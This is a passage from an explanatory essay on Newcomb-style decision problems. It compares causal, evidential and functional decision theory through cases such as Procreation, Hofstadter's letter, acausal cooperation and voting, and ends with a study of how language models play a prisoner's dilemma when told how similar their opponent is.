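Greene finds no earlier theory that passes all these tests. David Gauthier's theory doesn't specify the point in time from which to judge a plan. Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser" sticks to her earlier resolutions, but she has none if nobody warned her about the Predictor. The evidential version of Meacham's cohesive theory recommends not smoking. The causal version requires the probability, before the agent has any evidence, that the forecast still lies in the future, and Greene doubts that it can be specified. He suggests that FDT may avoid this problem.

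Greene prefers to test theories because it seems odd to him that rationality could be a handicap among people with equal abilities, beliefs and luck. A two-boxer can answer that people facing Newcomb's problem don't have equal luck, because some face a full box and others an empty one. Greene's approach is also limited when the Predictor made the forecast before the agent was born. Her decision theory can't have influenced that forecast, and Greene says an experiment would then test whatever produced her rather than her way of deciding.

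### Procreation

Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that which agent does better depends on how we measure success, what the environment is like and what the agents care about. In his blackmail case, the person who pays does better if we look only at the choice in front of her, but an agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT) may do better over a lifetime. An engineer designing an agent would have to consider these long-term effects, but would be unwise to build an FDT agent for a world where someone punishes agents for following FDT.

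For a world like ours, Schwarz would build a causalist who cares about other people. Suppose the twins in the prisoner's dilemma face the sentences given earlier, and each minds the other's years in prison as much as her own. If one twin stays silent, they serve two years in total if the other also stays silent and eight if she confesses. If one twin confesses, they serve eight years in total if the other stays silent and ten if she also confesses. Each should therefore stay silent whatever the other does, so CDT recommends silence.

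Schwarz also describes a case, Procreation, in which FDT seems to make its followers' lives worse. You are deciding whether to have a child and know that it would make you miserable. You have reason to believe that your father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, you would probably not exist, and you would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT recommends having the child. A follower of CDT reasons that she already exists whatever she decides, so she doesn't have a child and is happier. A reader objected that a long line of such ancestors leads to contradiction, and Schwarz answered that he meant the father's choice to be only probably the same as yours.

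This problem seems fair by FDT's own standards, because it penalizes nobody for the theory they use and your father's choice depends on the same function as yours. Yet among the people who face the choice, followers of CDT have better lives. FDT's defenders could reply that FDT allows more of its followers to exist, but that helps only if we count people who never exist as having done badly.

### Imposing one theory on everyone

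Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that decision theorists say one theory outperforms another without defining performance. His definition uses structural equations, a standard tool for modeling causes. Each variable has an equation containing its direct causes and an "error term" for all other influences. An agent is a particular set of values for the error terms, and a population is a distribution of agents.

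In Sjölander's model, one variable stands for the decision theory an agent follows and another for her beliefs about the world. He imagines a policymaker who could make everyone follow the same theory, d, perhaps through education. The theory's score is E(U(d)), the average utility people would have if everyone followed d.

He also proposes personal decision theory, which tells you to choose the act you expect to be best for you in particular. He defines CDT as choosing the act with the best average effect in the population. For example, suppose 60% of people would be content only if they smoked and 40% only if they didn't. Everyone would smoke under CDT as he defines it, and 60% would be content, while under personal decision theory everyone would do what suits them and all would be content.

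Sjölander proves that personal decision theory scores at least as well as any other theory, assuming that people have correct beliefs about whatever they must consider to apply their theory and that a theory affects people's utility only through the acts they choose. Under the same assumptions, CDT scores at least as well as EDT.

The argument depends largely on the first assumption, which gives followers of personal decision theory perfect knowledge of what each act would do for them but lets followers of CDT know only the averages. Most causalists would use the more detailed knowledge if they had it, and Sjölander suspects that some authors already understand CDT that way.

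The second assumption fails in Newcomb's problem if the theory someone follows can affect the forecast. Let Δ be the increase in the probability of a two-boxing forecast when the policymaker imposes CDT instead of EDT. CDT gets everyone the visible $1,000 but costs them the million more often, so its score minus EDT's is

$1,000 − $1,000,000 × Δ.

CDT therefore yields more than EDT if Δ is below 0.001 and less if Δ is above it. Personal decision theory also recommends two-boxing and yields the same as CDT. If the Predictor goes only by things like age and sex, Δ is zero and CDT yields $1,000 more than EDT. If the imposed theory completely determines the forecast, Δ is 1 and EDT yields $999,000 more than CDT. A theory that has people two-box at random some of the time could yield more than either, if a small chance of two-boxing hardly changes the forecast.

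The threshold of 0.001 is the same as in EDT's calculation, but it applies to a different quantity. EDT considers how much more probable the million is *given that* the agent takes one box, while Sjölander considers how much more probable it would become if someone *made* the agent follow a theory that recommends one box. With Neal's Predictor, who sorts people into categories, the first difference was 54 percentage points. The second is zero if the categories are, for example, gene variants, because education doesn't change those. In that case, EDT recommends one-boxing and Sjölander's measure favors two-boxing.

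### Is any measure neutral?

Sjölander's measure is precise but not neutral, because it counts only what a theory causes. An evidentialist would instead ask how well people who follow the theory do on average. A defender of FDT would ask what would happen if the decision function had a different output, even if no teaching could change that output. A two-boxer can accept all of Sjölander's results as advice about which theory to teach and still deny that they determine what she should do once the forecast has been made. Sjölander doesn't expect everyone to accept his framework, and he challenges critics to offer an equally explicit one.

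In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow offers causalists a different measure, proposing that the sign of rational choice is how much wealth people create in the long run, not how much they end up with. This favors two-boxers, whose choice adds $1,000 to whatever the Predictor put in the opaque box. But a one-boxer has no reason to accept this measure unless she already agrees that only what her choice causes should count.

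Schwarz traces the disagreement to what counts as facing "the same choice". Ahmed compares people who have the same information, Schwarz compares people for whom everything outside their control is the same, and defenders of FDT compare everyone who meets a certain type of problem, even if some of them see a million and others see an empty box. Schwarz admits he can't justify his own comparison without begging the question, and he thinks the others can't justify theirs either.

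He seems to be right, but we can still use the winnings to check whether someone applies her own measure consistently. An evidentialist who appeals to average returns in Newcomb's problem has to explain why they don't count in Weatherson's game. Defenders of the policy view can count average returns in both, but then they have to use the same measure in the bomb case, where it can favor taking the box with the bomb.

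## Does the reasoning extend to agents who never interact?

Newcomb's predictor examines you before you choose, but most people whose choices resemble yours have never heard of you. If the universe is large enough, some beings like you also live too far away to ever affect you. If your choice is still evidence about theirs, the argument for one-boxing may also support cooperating with them.

### A prisoner's dilemma with Newcomb's prizes

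Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two puzzles differ only in their trappings. He imagined two people in separate rooms, each of whom may take $1,000. If one of them leaves it, the other receives $1,000,000. Taking the thousand counts as defecting and leaving it as cooperating, so you get:

| | Your twin cooperates | Your twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
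| **You defect** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the Newcomb payoffs, except that the million depends on your twin's choice instead of a forecast. Lewis thought this difference didn't matter. He argued that a prediction could come during or after your choice, as long as you can't influence it, and that nobody has to make one. The million only has to depend on some process that someone *could* use to predict your choice. A replica of you facing the same decision would be such a process. Another person in your situation is also a replica, though perhaps a poor one.

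A poor replica is good enough to set EDT against CDT. Let m be the probability that your twin does whatever you do. The EDT values are:

- Cooperating: $1,000,000 × m
- Defecting: $1,001,000 × (1 − m) + $1,000 × m = $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × m

Under EDT, cooperating is better when the probability m that the two agents make the same choice is above 0.5005, which is also the threshold for the Predictor's reliability. If m is 0.8, the expected payoff is $800,000 for cooperating and $201,000 for defecting. Under CDT, defecting is $1,000 better whatever m is, and Lewis would defect "no matter how much alike the two partners may be."

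If the chance of a match differs between the two acts, the threshold applies to the average. Suppose your twin would match you 20% of the time if you cooperate and 90% of the time if you defect. The average is 0.55, so EDT recommends cooperating. Cooperating doubles your chance of the million, from 10% to 20%, but you will probably get nothing. Neal suspects that with these figures, people who favor EDT would be more willing to cooperate than to take one box.

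The tickle defense would apply here if shared inclinations explained the match between two people's choices. Ahmed, quoted by Neal, answers that the two may instead share a way of deliberating. However well you know your desires and your leanings as you deliberate, you learn what you will choose only by deciding.

### Hofstadter's letter

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the term superrationality for cooperation based on the expectation that others will reason as you do. In *Sanity and Survival*, Hofstadter (1985) describes a letter he sent to twenty friends, asking each to answer C (cooperate) or D (defect). Each friend's answer counted as their move in a separate prisoner's dilemma with each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators would get $3 each, and two defectors would get $1 each. If one cooperated and the other defected, the defector would get $5 and the cooperator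 nothing. Each friend would get $57 in total if all twenty cooperated and $19 if all twenty defected.

Hofstadter argued that if a problem has a rational answer, every rational person will reach it, just as two children in different states who divide 507 by 13 should both get 39. If all twenty players in his game are rational, then either they all cooperate and get $57 each, or they all defect and get $19 each, so they should cooperate. He thought you should cooperate even if the other players' answers were already on your desk in sealed envelopes. A child who corrects her answer from 49 to 39 changes her opinion about what is in the other children's envelopes without imagining that their answers have changed.

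Fourteen of the friends defected and six cooperated, so defectors got $43 each and cooperators $15. One defector did assume that the others thought as he did. He guessed from his own wavering that about a third of them would cooperate, and then chose his best reply as if their answers were fixed. Some cooperators had other reasons, such as not wanting to go on record as a defector.

A causalist can accept most of Hofstadter's argument. She agrees that rational people will all give the same answer, but she thinks they will all defect, because defecting pays more whatever the others do. The assumption that everyone reasons alike rules out a mixture of answers but doesn't determine which answer is rational. To conclude that you should cooperate, you have to choose by comparing a world where everyone cooperates with one where everyone defects, and EDT and CDT disagree about whether you should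 choose that way.

Superrational players don't always act alike, because they can randomize. In another of Hofstadter's games, any of twenty people can claim a billion dollars, but a claimant gets the money only if nobody else claims it. They do best if each rolls a twenty-sided die and claims the money only on one particular number, which gives about a 38% chance that someone wins.

### Do you control a distant copy?

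An exact copy removes any doubt about how alike the two players are. Suppose you are a computer program that always responds to the same input in the same way. Someone copies you, moves the copy light-years away, and gives you both identical inputs and Lewis's choice.

Some one-boxers conclude that you control what the copy does. If you want a word to appear on its whiteboard, you can write it on yours, and nothing you try will make the two boards differ. You will both get $1,000,000 or both get $1,000. A causalist who is 1% confident that the copy will cooperate values cooperating at $10,000, even though she knows she will get $1,000,000 if she cooperates. These one-boxers also think you can control the past. Suppose someone recorded your state on Monday, along with the rules that govern how it changes. Your choice on Friday determines what anyone who runs that record will find, although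 it changes nothing about Monday.

Leslie (1991) had already introduced the word "quasi-causing" for this. If you have a double in the other half of the universe and want a bird killed there, you only have to throw a stone at one here. Leslie grants that this isn't true causation, but thinks it is just as good for making sure things get done.

Some defenders of FDT reply that it is misleading to say *you* control these things. A Predictor may foresee that you will take one box without knowing what you would draw on a whiteboard. It has worked out the result of your decision algorithm, which is only a small part of you. The algorithm runs once in the Predictor's forecast and again in your head, and it controls what follows from each run. On this view, the box is full because the algorithm one-boxes. You as a whole person could control the past only if an exact copy of you existed earlier,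 and even then you could control only what happened after that copy chose.

This dispute is partly about what "you" means, since both sides would one-box and cooperate with the copy. But it affects how many agents the argument applies to, because nobody has an exact copy as far as we know, while many strangers might share the few steps of reasoning that determine a choice in a simple game.

A causalist can resist both descriptions with the same answer she gives about an infallible Predictor. She can agree that the copy will match her and still say that she would get $1,000 more by defecting.

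### Cooperation across a large universe

If agents' choices can be linked without any contact between them, the agents might also be able to trade. In this kind of exchange, called acausal trade, each agent works out what the other wants and how the other reasons. Each then does something the other wants because she expects the other to reciprocate only if she does so. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) proposes a kind of cooperation that relies mainly on similarity between the agents.

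In a version of Hofstadter's letter, each of twenty people can either give the other nineteen $2 each or take $5 for herself. Everyone gets $38 if all of them give and $5 if all of them take. Under EDT, you should give if the expected number of other givers is more than 2.5 higher when you give than when you take. This means each of the others must be about 13 percentage points more likely to give if you do.

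Oesterheld thinks we are rarely in this position on Earth, because we usually know too much about other people. Suppose a postal worker with an excellent record of predicting the answers tells you that 18 of the other 19 people will take the money. Your choice then gives you almost no evidence about theirs, and you should take your $5. You should also take it if you hear that they will all give. If everyone gets such a report, everyone may do worse than if nobody had gotten one.

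If the universe is large enough, Oesterheld argues, some agents beyond the part we can observe probably think about these problems much as we do. He imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little of it remains. She can reduce it further, which is worth 1 unit to her, or create a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 units to distant agents with other values. Elsewhere, an agent who values art may already have most of the art she could want, in a world full of suffering that she could easily relieve. Both do much better if each serves the other's values. With just these two agents, helping has the higher evidential value if it indicates that the other is more than one percentage point more likely to help, because 1% of 100 units is 1 unit.

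The argument needs these assumptions:

- **Similarity.** Distant agents reason enough like you that your decision to help is evidence that they will help too. They must also want different things, since nobody needs a special reason to promote her own values. So how an agent decides can't depend too closely on what she wants.
- **Knowledge of their values.** You can make a reasonable guess about what they want, they care about what happens in your part of the universe, and you can provide some of it cheaply. Oesterheld looks for clues in biological and cultural evolution, and claims only that we can get at least weak evidence.
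- **Reasoning likewise about you.** They are also thinking about agents they will never meet, and they treat the link between choices as a reason to help. They don't need to check what you did. The agents you help also don't have to be the ones who help you, because your choice may be evidence about others who can benefit you but whom you can't benefit.

Oesterheld recommends that all the cooperators maximize the same weighted sum of everyone's values. They would have to agree on the weights without talking. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) treats this as a bargaining problem in which the agents are uncertain about one another's values and circumstances.

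With enough agents, almost any positive correlation between their choices and ours would lead EDT to recommend giving. In the $2 game with a million other participants, it would be enough if our giving were evidence that each of them was just 0.00025 percentage points more likely to give. But the conclusion is harder to trust, because nobody can measure a correlation that small or easily rule out that some distant agents tend to do the opposite of what we do.

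A causalist has no comparable reason to help. Even committing in advance could influence only copies made of her later, not agents elsewhere whose minds don't come from hers. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published Oesterheld's paper, lists work on the idea up to 2025 in its *Overview* but doesn't currently treat it as a research priority.

### From a predictor to a peer

Neal thinks it matters that a Predictor makes a forecast about you in particular, while a peer only resembles you. His example is a pair of embezzlers, Alice and Sue, who have each arranged for their employer to pay the other $1,000,000. At the last moment, each can replace that payment with $1,000 for herself. Sue may be a rough simulation of Alice, but she is an equally good simulation of any other embezzler of the same type. Neal therefore compares their situation to his impersonal Newcomb problem, in which the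 Predictor has observed only other people.

Alice's choice is evidence about Sue's because Alice doesn't know how common cooperation is among people like them. Suppose she is about as sure of the rate as if she had seen five out of ten such people cooperate. By Neal's formula, cooperating should raise her probability that Sue cooperates from 50% to 54.5%, and defecting should lower it to 45.5%. By EDT's standards, cooperating is then about $90,000 better than defecting. EDT stops recommending cooperation only when she knows as much as she would from seeing half of about 1,000 such people cooperate.

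Neal thinks Alice should defect, for the same reason he takes both boxes in the impersonal problem. He suspects that people who dislike this conclusion are rejecting the assumption that Alice cares only about money.

An evidentialist can reply, as she does about the towns with full and empty boxes, that Alice doesn't know which kind of population she belongs to. EDT doesn't require anyone to have modeled Alice. Her choice may be weaker evidence about a peer than about a Predictor, but that evidence is still a reason to cooperate.

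The difference matters more under FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares describe twins who know that they reach their conclusions by the same reasoning from the same considerations. An FDT agent asks how that reasoning should conclude, and cooperates because both twins will act on the answer. But if Alice and Sue tend to choose alike only because they had similar schooling, their choices may not depend on a common computation. FDT then apparently recommends defecting, for the same reason it recommends smoking in the lesion case. So an FDT agent may cooperate with fewer peers than an evidentialist would.

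### Voting

Ahmed compares a large election to a prisoner's dilemma with many players. One vote hardly ever changes the result, so a self-interested person seems to have no reason to spend an hour casting one. But an altruist may have a reason. Neal cites an argument by Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan that doubling the number of voters halves the chance that your vote is decisive but doubles the number of people who benefit if it is.

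To keep the problem simple, Neal considers self-interested voters in a referendum that passes only if more than half of those eligible vote yes. If you think you are typical, your yes vote is evidence that most people will vote yes, just as taking one box in the impersonal problem is evidence that most people take one. EDT recommends voting if this good news is worth more to you than the trouble of voting. CDT recommends staying home, and Neal agrees.

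He also describes an election in which EDT's advice sounds strange. You support the liberal candidate. You are tolerant, which inclines people to be liberal, and conscientious, which inclines them to be conservative. Your choice whether to vote is evidence about how many conscientious people will vote, but not about anyone else's turnout. Most conscientious people support the conservative, so your voting would be bad news for your candidate. EDT therefore recommends staying home, even if voting takes so little effort that CDT recommends it.

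An evidentialist can question the setup, because a conscientious liberal's choice would probably be stronger evidence about other conscientious liberals than about conscientious conservatives. If so, voting could be good news. But Neal can stipulate that the liberal's choice is equally good evidence about both groups, and then the evidentialist has to accept the advice.

Yudkowsky and Soares deny that voting is irrational and say that FDT agents form successful voting coalitions. Suppose 10,000 people reason the same way about whether to vote, so they will all vote or all stay home. Each should weigh the effect of 10,000 votes against the time and effort of her own trip to the polls. People who share her background but not her reasoning don't count toward the 10,000, so an FDT agent may have much less reason to vote than an evidentialist.

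### Telling language models how similar they are

Language models may face such problems more often than people do, because many AI agents run on the same model. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, August 2026) reports experiments in which nine models played a single-round prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperated, each got 2 points, and if both defected, each got 1. If only one defected, the defector got 3 points and the other player got none. The researchers told each model to maximize its own points and said the other agent's way of reasoning about such problems was X% similar to its own, where X ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. They collected ten responses from each model at each similarity level.

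Suppose the other player does what you do with probability s and otherwise defects. Cooperating is worth 2s points on average and defecting is worth 1, so EDT recommends cooperating when s is above 0.5.

When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When the prompt gave a similarity percentage, six models went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, switching by 60% to 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never above that. GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection throughout. When Kundu and colleagues increased the benefits of cooperation, which lowered the threshold to 20% and then 10%, three of the models cooperated nearly every time once similarity reached 10% to 30%.

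Most of the models' written reasoning was about getting more points for themselves, and concern for the players' combined score was rare. Superrational arguments became more common as similarity rose. At 100% similarity, one response from Claude Haiku 4.5 contained the causalist's answer to Hofstadter, that both players would see that defecting dominates and would therefore both defect.

The wording also affected some models. When Kundu and colleagues told them how *different* the other player was, Gemma 4 31B cooperated only if the difference was 0%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 always defected. An evidentialist should treat "80% similar" and "20% different" alike, so these two models were responding to more than the strength of the evidence.

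The percentages in these trials didn't measure anything. In a second set of trials, Kundu and colleagues tested five of the models and attributed the score to one of ten sources. Seven were published sets of questions, including expert-level exam questions, moral dilemmas, a personality test and Newcomb-like problems. The others were the models' own play in this kind of prisoner's dilemma, random die rolls and coin tosses. Agreement about Newcomb-like problems should be much better evidence about the other player's choice than matching coin tosses, but the source made little difference. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognized the random scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when the random score was 100%. Cooperating on the basis of a random score is a mistake even by EDT's standards, because matching coin tosses are no evidence about what the other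 player will do.

Kundu and colleagues then calculated real similarity scores for pairs of models and had them play again. When the scores were based on matching answers to Newcomb-like questions, the models averaged 1.43 points (1 means that both players defect, and 2 that both cooperate). They averaged 1.55 when they read each other's answers and explanations and judged the similarity themselves. The gap was wider for the exam questions, with averages of 1.02 and 1.62, because the models judged themselves to be much more alike than their answers were.

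Pairs that cooperated earned more than pairs that defected, but this can't show which way of reasoning is correct. Kundu and colleagues point out that a causalist who regards the similarity as mere correlation will defect at any percentage. She can also argue that each model in a cooperating pair would have earned one more point by defecting.
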